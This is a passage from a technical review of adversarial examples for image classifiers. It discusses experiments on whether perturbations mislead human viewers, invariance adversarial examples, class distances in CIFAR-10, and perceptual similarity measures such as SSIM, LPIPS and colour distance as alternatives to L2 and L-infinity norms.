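An attack can change the label an ordinary network assigns by altering only faint patterns that people ignore. Adversarial training makes a network much less sensitive to those patterns. The attack then has to alter more robust features, such as an outline or a patch of colour, many of which people also use to recognise objects.

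Attacks on adversarially trained networks also need larger perturbations, which could mislead more people just because they are larger. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, ruled this out by comparing perturbations with the same L2 budget. They made the perturbations with four versions of ResNet-50, one ordinary and three adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The images were ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels in nine broad categories, such as dog, bird and crab.

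The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then picked one of the nine categories, with no time limit for answering. At an L2 norm of 30, perturbations from the ordinary network had very little effect on people's answers. With perturbations from the network trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. Varying the display time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

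Gaziv and colleagues also aimed perturbations at particular wrong categories. People picked the target category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Blending in part of a real photograph from the target category, within the same size limit, had almost no effect, so the direction of the perturbation mattered far more than its size.

In photographs of this size, a norm of 30 is an RMS change of about 20 levels, equivalent to an L2 norm of 4.3 on CIFAR-10. The effect began at smaller sizes, with people choosing the target category 10% of the time at a norm of about 9, which corresponds to 1.3 on CIFAR-10. A perturbation that uses a full 8/255 budget has an L2 norm of 1.74, so it is unsurprising that some of Bartoldson and colleagues' images were deceptive. The comparison is loose because Gaziv and colleagues found that networks trained against L-infinity perturbations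 were much less effective at steering people's choices.

At any given perturbation size, the network adversarially trained at a budget of 3 misled people more than those trained at 1 or 10, so more adversarial training was not always better. Even with the most effective network, a perturbation typically had to be about twice as large to change people's answers as often as it changed those of a second network of the same type.

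Adversarially trained networks are therefore only a partial guide to human vision. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and Lapid, 2026) compared four strong robust ImageNet classifiers with the choices of 60 people, using images designed to make other pairs of models disagree. All four classifiers predicted people's answers better than chance, but less well than the majority answers of other participants did. Another 17 models from RobustBench showed the same pattern. An image that fools a robust network may also mislead people, but confirming this requires testing it on people.

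### Short glimpses and limited choices

Perturbations from ordinary networks can also affect people who see the image only briefly. For *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues built perturbations that fooled ten ImageNet networks at once. They gave each network an extra layer that blurred the image towards its edges, as the eye does. Participants saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns that cut short further processing, and then chose between two classes.

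The perturbations changed pixel values by 32 levels, enough for people to notice. To check whether noise alone caused the errors, the researchers also showed images with the same perturbation flipped upside down, a version that hardly affected the networks. In the cat-and-dog sessions, 22 of the 35 participants made more errors with the original perturbation than with the flipped one, and the average difference was statistically significant.

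In another test, neither answer was correct. A participant might see an airplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". People chose the attack's target class more often than chance. This is better evidence that the perturbation carried information about a class, though the perturbation limit was slightly larger, at 40 levels.

Elsayed and colleagues concluded that people with unlimited time would generally still name the original object. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested this more directly. They repeated the cat-and-dog task without a time limit and found an error rate of 13.5% with the perturbation and 8.9% with its flipped version. Some of the effect thus remains when people can look for as long as they like, but the perturbation may simply have covered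 up useful details. (Their main brief-viewing experiment has the same numbers of participants as the 2018 one and appears to use the same data, so it should not count as a replication.)

Later experiments used smaller perturbations and a more sensitive question. People saw two altered versions of one photograph, with no time limit, and chose which looked more like, for example, a cat, even if the photograph showed something else. With changes of only 2 levels, they chose the version that the attack had pushed towards the class in question on 52% of trials. This was only just above the 50% expected from guessing, but statistically reliable with almost 400 participants. A neural network that had played no part in making the perturbations chose the version pushed towards the class 85.3% of the time.

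A perturbation can slightly bias people's choice between two images without leading them to name a different object. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single images, participants made relatively few errors even with perturbations of 16 levels.

*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) re-examined claims that people can guess the labels networks give to adversarial images. Agreement between people and networks was weak, and it depended on which images and answer options the experimenters offered. Some participants seemed to make educated guesses from simple features such as colour. Agreement fell almost to chance when the researchers controlled for these factors.

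This is a particular problem for Fort's lecture demonstration because its list of classes was short. The CIFAR-10 naming studies did better by offering all ten classes, but participants couldn't answer "none of these" or "I can't tell". Someone who saw only a coloured blur still had to pick a class, and would be right about one time in ten by chance.

### Naming after the smallest perturbations

None of these experiments used minimal-norm perturbations of CIFAR-10 images. For ordinary networks, such perturbations are very unlikely to change what people name. They usually change each value by one or two levels, and Veerabadran and colleagues' participants made few naming errors at 16 levels, though on larger photographs.

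Adversarially trained networks are a harder case. Fooling Croce and Hein's L-infinity-trained network took a change of 6.1 levels on average, which is below the budget at which Bartoldson and colleagues judged 7% of test images invalid, so most images should still be easy to name. But on the best current networks, most images need a change of more than 8 levels. If training continues to improve, the smallest change that fools a network will more often also change the object, as it always would with a perfect classifier.

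### Networks that are not sensitive enough

A network can also fail by keeping its original label after the object has changed. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call an image of this kind an invariance adversarial example. Take a classifier F, an original image x that it labels correctly, and an altered image x′ within a distance ε. Then x′ is an invariance adversarial example if

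- F(x′) = F(x), so the classifier's label stays the same;
- people give x′ a different class from x, and agree that it belongs to some class.

ε* is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes people name another class. Suppose ε* is 6 levels for a picture of a horse, and the altered picture looks like a dog. A network that outputs "horse" for every change of up to 8 levels counts as robust on this image by the usual test, even though people would judge its label for the altered picture to be wrong.

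Setting the budget at 5 levels would avoid this error but leave the network unprotected against many larger changes that keep the horse easy to recognise, such as a slight overall brightening. No single budget avoids both errors unless the norm ranks changes as people do, with every image of a horse closer to the original than any image of something else.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance measure is as hard as solving the classification problem. A computer that had the measure could label any new image correctly by copying the label of the closest known example.

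Researchers tested the argument on handwritten digits, the only images for which networks could then resist large perturbations. One network had been proven to label at least 87% of test images correctly under any L-infinity change of up to 0.4. The researchers altered 100 digits within that limit to look more like similar digits of another class, and asked 40 people to label the results. The network kept the original label for 96% of the images, but agreed with people on only 63%. It agreed with people on 12% of the 50 digits that one of the researchers edited by hand, about the same as guessing.

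The proof correctly guaranteed that the network's label would not change, but this was the wrong guarantee for images in which the digit itself had changed. Ordinary networks did better on such images. When people named a new digit after an automatically generated change of up to 0.3, an undefended network gave the same answer as they did 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that budget never did. Training on rotated and shifted digits helped the robust networks somewhat, but those trained at large budgets still did worse than the undefended one.

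For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues suspected only that networks trained to resist changes of 32 levels might already be too insensitive. Bartoldson and colleagues' deceptive images suggest that the problem begins at 8 levels. A network with 100% robust accuracy against changes of that size would have to give all of those images their original labels, although most of the raters saw a different animal or vehicle. By the raters' judgment, it would be wrong on about 3% of the test set. Bartoldson and colleagues also show an attacked training image of a horse that could pass for a dog, so adversarial training may teach some of these errors directly.

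Borji studies a more extreme version, in which the perturbation is as large as possible without changing the network's label. He considers it an open question whether training against small perturbations makes a network better or worse at detecting these large ones.

### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) provide a reply to the worry that budgets of 8 levels are too large. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, they measured the L-infinity distance from each CIFAR-10 image to the nearest training image of a different class. The smallest distance between two training images was 0.212, or 54 levels, which is nearly seven times the budget of 8. The smallest distance between a test image and a training image was 0.220.

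They then proved that a classifier can be both accurate and robust when classes are this far apart. Their classifier picks the class of the closest training image. Suppose an attacker changes a training image of a horse by up to 8 levels. Every training image of another class was at least 54 levels from the original, so it is still at least 46 levels from the altered image. The original horse is at most 8 levels away, so the classifier still labels the altered image a horse. The same reasoning works for any change smaller than 27 levels, half the distance between the classes.

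Photographs of different classes in CIFAR-10 are far enough apart, at least in L-infinity, that their closeness does not force a conflict between accuracy and robustness. Yang and colleagues conclude that robust models lose accuracy because of current training methods, not because of the data.

An altered horse can look like a dog without being close to any particular photograph of a dog, so the distances between photographs in the dataset do not show that people would still see a horse. Sharif and colleagues' limit of 25.5 levels is below 27, yet people misnamed 64% of the images built to mislead them.

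Handwritten digits show this more directly, because both groups of researchers used them. Yang and colleagues found a smallest distance of 0.737 between training digits of different classes, so their proof covers changes of up to half that, about 0.37. With changes limited to 0.3, Tramèr and colleagues altered the digit that people named in 21% of automatic attempts and 26% of manual ones. In those cases, the provably robust classifier would be wrong because it would still give the original digit.

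The L-infinity distance also overstates how different photographs look, because two photographs almost always differ strongly somewhere, if only at the edge of an object. An attack can make small, coordinated changes everywhere, which may change how the image looks overall much more than one large difference would.

A robust classifier may exist and still be impossible to learn from examples. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this for an artificial family of problems. Each has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and a simple learning method always reaches 100% accuracy on clean data. But every learning method averages below 51% robust accuracy over the family, because the training examples are not enough to determine which of the possible robust rules is right. Yang and colleagues leave open how to train the networks that are possible according to their theorem.

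## Measures meant to follow human vision more closely

Two changes with the same norm can look very different, so researchers have tried to replace L2 and L-infinity with measures modelled on human vision. Any of these can serve as the distance D in the definition of an adversarial example, and attacks can minimise them. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) presents an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation under L1, L2, a colour distance or LPIPS, which measures the distance between the features a network computes for two images. Nearly all the evidence that such measures match human judgement comes from images larger than CIFAR-10's, which are 32 by 32 pixels.

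### SSIM

Zhou Wang and colleagues published the structural similarity index (SSIM) in 2004. It compares two images patch by patch. If the pixel values in a patch have mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ in one image, and μ₂ and σ₂ in the other, the score for that patch is

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + A) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + A) × (2σ₁₂ + B) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + B)

where σ₁₂ is the covariance between the two patches. On the 0-to-1 scale, the constants are usually A = 0.0001 and B = 0.0009, which prevent division by zero. The first factor compares brightness. The second is the product of a contrast term, which compares σ₁ with σ₂, and a structure term, which is high if both patches get lighter and darker in the same places. Averaging over all patches gives a score between −1 and 1, with 1 for identical images.

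Unlike a norm, SSIM takes texture into account. If an attacker adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, or 2.6 levels, the second factor falls to 0.90 in a perfectly flat patch of sky but only to 0.998 in a patch of grass with a standard deviation of 0.15. SSIM also gives little weight to uniform brightening. Raising every value of an image from around 0.5 to around 0.6 produces an L2 norm of 5.5 but leaves SSIM at about 0.98.

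Sharif and colleagues found that SSIM can be high for images of different subjects and low for images that look alike. Photographs of two different animals had an SSIM of 0.89, while a noisy copy of one scored only 0.77 against its original. Any threshold that accepts the noisy copy would also accept the other animal. The slightly rotated CIFAR-10 horse that a network labelled "truck" had an SSIM of 0.36 with the original.

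SSIM carries some information that the norm lacks, even at 32 by 32 pixels. In Sharif and colleagues' L2 naming study, people correctly named far more of the attacked images when the attack had started from a high-SSIM image, although the norm was the same. This result does not show whether people could see the perturbations. SSIM's usual patch is also 11 pixels wide, about a third of the width of a CIFAR-10 image, so one patch often mixes the object with its background.

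An attacker can exploit the way SSIM averages patches. In *Demiguise Attack*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021) replaced L2 with SSIM as the penalty in Carlini and Wagner's attack and found that noise collected along the image's four sides. This is probably because fewer patches include the pixels near the border, so changes there add less to the penalty.

### LPIPS

Richard Zhang, Phillip Isola and colleagues introduced Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) in 2018. It feeds both images through a trained classifier, such as AlexNet, and compares what happens inside. At each position in a layer, the network produces a list of numbers, one per filter. LPIPS scales each list to length 1, giving a for the first image and b for the second, and computes

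LPIPS = sum over layers of (1 / HW) × sum over positions of ‖w ⊙ (a − b)‖²

where H and W are the height and width of the layer. The list w has one weight per filter, fitted to people's judgements, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.

For example, suppose a position has the activations (3, 4) for one image and (4, 3) for the other. After scaling to length 1, these become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and with weights of 1 the squared difference is 0.08. If the second image gives (6, 8) instead, the difference is zero, because scaling keeps only the proportions between activations.

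LPIPS agrees with people more often than L2 or SSIM does on images nearly as small as CIFAR-10's. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) used a dataset in which people had seen an image patch with two distorted versions and picked the one closer to the original. Ghildyal and Liu scaled the patches to 64 by 64 pixels. In the 12,227 cases where all raters agreed, LPIPS matched their choice 92.4% of the time, compared with 80.8% for SSIM and 79.7% for L2. The distortions included blurry or badly coloured output from image-processing software, so the comparison tests how well each measure ranks differences, not whether people can see a very small one.

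#### A study of adversarial images

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tested LPIPS on adversarial perturbations of photographs from ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth class of ImageNet. Online participants saw two images for one second each, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between, and said whether the images were the same. They gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. When the images were identical, they answered "different" 4.1% of the time.

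The perturbations came from seven attacks at three strengths each. Five each limited one of L-infinity size, L2 size, changes to JPEG coefficients, spatial warping or recolouring. The other two, PPGD and LPA, limited LPIPS. PPGD works like PGD, and LPA uses a penalty like Carlini and Wagner's. The table shows how often people answered "different".

| Attack and limits | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
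| L-infinity: 2, 4 and 8 levels | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2: 2.4, 4.7 and 9.4 | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG coefficients | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| Spatial warping | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD, LPIPS: 0.25, 0.5 and 1 | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA, LPIPS: 0.25, 0.5 and 1 | 14% | 27% | 45% |

The average LPIPS distance for each attack, measured with AlexNet, correlated at 0.94 with the share of "different" answers. Even an untrained network gave a better correlation than L2.

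This correlation compares averages for whole attacks, so it does not show that LPIPS predicts which individual perturbations are visible. In the last two rows of the table, both attacks had an LPIPS limit of 0.5, but people noticed LPA's changes three times as often as PPGD's. PPGD may not have used its full limit. If both attacks did, the gap shows that perturbations with the same LPIPS distance can be noticed at very different rates.

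How often people notice a perturbation also depends on the task. Here people noticed L-infinity changes of 8 levels 39% of the time, but the rate was above 80% in Redgrave and Czajka's experiment, where participants had an example of a strong perturbation as a guide. A visibility threshold from one experiment may therefore be wrong for another.

If the photographs were 224 pixels on each side, the small and medium L2 limits would correspond, in root-mean-square change, to norms of 0.34 and 0.67 on CIFAR-10. The smallest perturbations for Croce and Hein's ordinary and L-infinity-trained networks had average norms of 0.21 and 0.73. People would probably miss most changes of either size under these viewing conditions.

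#### LPIPS at 32 by 32 pixels

The standard AlexNet is designed for much larger images. Its first layer moves in steps of four pixels, so a CIFAR-10 image produces only a 7 by 7 grid of positions in that layer and a 3 by 3 grid in the second. The other three layers that LPIPS uses have a single position each, so they contain no information about where a change is. Enlarging the image first avoids this but makes it blurry or blocky, unlike the images the network was trained on. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a separate AlexNet for their CIFAR-10 experiments, but their study with people covered only ImageNet-100.

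*Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) provides the closest check of LPIPS against human judgment on CIFAR-10. It tested whether people find two images similar when a network represents them almost identically. People made two-way choices, and the test was then repeated with LPIPS in their place. For three adversarially trained networks, people's choices agreed with the network 96%, 82% and 39% of the time, while LPIPS agreed 87%, 54% and 4% of the time. LPIPS ranked the networks in the same order as people did but understated how similar people found the images. The experiment did not test whether people could see small changes.

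### Newer measures and unrestricted attacks

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), the most demanding recent test, compared 15 measures, including SSIM and LPIPS, with people's ratings of individual images and found none of them reliable. It studied six attacks without a norm limit, three that change colours and three that use diffusion models. Each of 346 participants rated 50 ImageNet photographs and 50 images from one attack, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

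The highest rank correlation was 0.46, for a network-based quality score called TOPIQ on an attack that shifts hue and saturation. SSIM's correlation on the same attack was only 0.07. For the other five attacks, no measure exceeded 0.27.

Participants did not see the originals, so an image could differ greatly from its original and still look natural. Many images also had only one or two ratings, which would weaken any correlation. But the images from one diffusion attack had about ten ratings each, and the best measure's correlation with the ratings was still only 0.10.

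Fazlija and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a model that accepts images and text, give the same ratings. It recognised 95% of the images from the most conspicuous colour attack as modified, but only 29% of those from the subtlest diffusion attack, even though people on average judged those to be modified too. Newer models may recognise more of the modified images.

### Attacking the measure itself

LPIPS uses a neural network, so it can be attacked in the same way as a classifier. Ghildyal and Liu used pairs of distorted patches in which people had unanimously judged one patch closer to the original. They perturbed that patch until the measure scored the other as closer. Using PGD with changes of up to 3.8 levels, they reversed 78% of the AlexNet-based LPIPS rankings that had agreed with people's judgements, compared with 54% for SSIM and 24% for L2. The perturbations that reversed LPIPS rankings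 had an average root-mean-square change of 1.3 levels. They checked by eye that the changes were hard to see but did not test this with participants.

Small perturbations reverse L2 rankings less easily than LPIPS rankings. By the triangle inequality, adding δ to an image changes its L2 distance from any other image by at most ‖δ‖₂, so a small perturbation can reverse an L2 ranking only if the two distances were already close. LPIPS has no such tight bound because a small change in pixels can greatly change the activations it compares.

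Some network-based measures resist attacks better than others. PGD reversed only 21% of the judgements made by DISTS, which compares structure and texture in smoothed network features. But changing a single pixel reversed 67%, compared with 82% for LPIPS and 18% for SSIM. *R-LPIPS* (2023) reports small L-infinity perturbations that produce large LPIPS distances on ImageNet-100, and proposes a more robust version of LPIPS.

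In these attacks, LPIPS scores are too high for changes that are hard to see. An attacker working within an LPIPS limit would instead look for conspicuous changes with low scores.

These weaknesses also limit what LPIPS can show about norms. *VeilLens* (2026) compares two attacks on large street photographs, both with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. One changed 99.3% of the pixels and had 7.7 times the LPIPS distance of the other, which changed 61.3%. The paper concludes that the L-infinity budget is a poor guide to "perceptual cost". Experiments with people support that conclusion, but a gap in LPIPS alone does not show that people would see a difference.

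### Colour distance

CIEDE2000 is a formula for the difference between two colours, which manufacturers use to check screens and printed materials. Equal steps in red, green and blue do not look equally large, and the formula corrects for this. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* gives a rough guide to its values: a difference below 1 is invisible, 1 to 2 is visible on close inspection, 2 to 10 is visible at a glance, and above 10 the two are different colours.

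CIEDE2000 compares one pair of colours at a time, so researchers have to combine 1,024 results for a CIFAR-10 image. *DASH* (2025) describes an attack that adds them up, while *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* (2025) uses their L2 norm. If every pixel changes by an invisible 0.5, the L2 norm is 16 and the sum is 512. If a single pixel changes by a very obvious 16, both are 16. CIEDE2000 improves the comparison of individual colours, but neither the sum nor the L2 norm accounts for position or texture.

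Changes meant to be less noticeable in colour can score worse on other measures. *Anti-I2V* (2026) perturbs photographs in a colour space designed around human vision and reports an SSIM of 0.80, compared with 0.82 to 0.86 for five other methods. The paper attributes this to SSIM's poor match with perception. That may be right, but only a test with people could show whether the colour changes are harder to see.

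*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) tests a colour attack on CIFAR-10, leaving out 1,467 test images that were not colourful enough. It reports LPIPS and DISTS scores but also includes a study with human participants, on the grounds that no measure represents human vision accurately. The CIEDE2000 thresholds do not appear to have been tested on single pixels in images this small.

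*DASH* lists several attacks that hide changes in fine detail, on the assumption that people can't see high spatial frequencies. This assumption is reasonable for a large photograph, but even the finest pattern in a CIFAR-10 image can be easy to see when the image is enlarged.

### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, multiplies the amount of brightness moved between pixels by how far it moves. Eric Wong, Frank Schmidt and Zico Kolter proposed it for adversarial examples in 2019. If a grey pixel of value 0.8 moves sideways on a black background, the L2 norm of the change is 1.13 whether it moves one pixel or twenty. The Wasserstein distance is 0.8 for one pixel and 16 for twenty, which fits the idea that a small shift is a small change.

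The Wasserstein distance can understate fine grain, because creating grain requires moving light by only one pixel. Conspicuous grain can therefore produce a smaller distance than a slight shift of an object. In its basic form, the distance also requires both images to have the same total brightness. On photographs of 299 by 299 pixels, Sen and colleagues found that this distance, SSIM and deep network features all matched people's judgements poorly. There seems to be no comparable test at CIFAR-10's size.

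### A separate threshold for each image

Another option is to keep the norm but vary the budget from image to image, allowing perhaps 2 levels for an airplane against clear sky and 8 for a frog among leaves. Sharif and colleagues suggest this but point out that it needs an automatic way to set each budget. Otherwise, a person has to look at every image.

Even a perfect threshold for each image would not be enough, because the frog photograph would need one threshold for the leaves and another for any plain background.

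Fazlija and colleagues tested an attack that searches for the smallest sufficient perturbation budget for each image. It fooled the target network on only 108 of 2,966 photographs, and people rated those images −0.52 on average, compared with 0.49 for the originals. The attack's budgets were chosen by testing other networks, so this does not rule out better results with budgets based on human vision.

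Combining measures does not automatically help either. The rotated horse still fails a test that requires both a small L2 norm for the perturbation and a high SSIM, and the photograph of a different animal still passes a test that requires only one of them.

### The case for keeping L2 and L-infinity

Norms have practical advantages over the alternatives because anyone can compute them exactly from two images, without choosing a network. LPIPS distances from AlexNet tend to be about twice those from a ResNet-50, according to Laidlaw and colleagues, so an LPIPS limit of 0.5 is hard to interpret unless a paper names the network. Some versions of LPIPS also use a squared distance, while others use its square root.

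Attacks within a norm limit are also simpler, because an exact rule brings a perturbation back within the limit. LPIPS has no such rule. PPGD has to approximate both the best step and the return to the limit, and each step takes about eight forward and seven backward passes before that return, compared with one of each for PGD. The method of returning to the limit also affects the result. Against one ImageNet-100 network, PPGD left an accuracy of 45.2% with one method and 28.7% with another at the same limit.

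Norms also make proofs easier. The formulas for flat boundaries and the certified lower bounds rely on the set of images within a norm limit having a simple shape. The set of images within an LPIPS limit has a complicated shape that depends on another network.

The most persuasive argument is that some failures are mistakes under any sensible measure of similarity. If an ordinary network stops recognising a horse after a change of one level per pixel value, it is wrong because people would still call the picture a horse, and researchers do not need a complete theory of vision to conclude this. The argument is weaker for budgets of 8 levels, where some images no longer fit their labels, though a benchmark could remove those images.

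Success within a norm limit proves much less. Laidlaw and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks against four kinds of attack, with limits of 8/255 for L-infinity and 1 for L2. The last column gives the share of images that each network labelled correctly under all four attacks.

| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | Warping | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
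| Against L-infinity | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| Against L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% |
| Against LPIPS | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

The L-infinity-trained network resists L-infinity attacks on about half the images, but resists all four attacks on only 1%. Training against perturbations limited by LPIPS instead raises that share to 27.8%, even though none of the four attacks was used in training. The LPIPS-trained network is less accurate than the L-infinity-trained one on clean images and under L-infinity attack. LPA, an attack that keeps perturbations within an LPIPS limit, still reduces the LPIPS-trained network's accuracy to 9.8%.

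Some of these failures may involve visible changes. In the ImageNet-100 study, people noticed medium-strength recolouring 42% of the time, but nobody tested the CIFAR-10 versions on people.

Borji would count any altered image as adversarial, whether or not the change is visible, if its correct label stays the same and the network misclassifies it. He argues that small norm limits cover only a small fraction of the changes that leave an object recognisable, and that errors on visible changes matter just as much and may be more common. He would plot accuracy against the strength of many kinds of change. His definition needs no measure of similarity, but someone still has to decide whether each altered image keeps its label.
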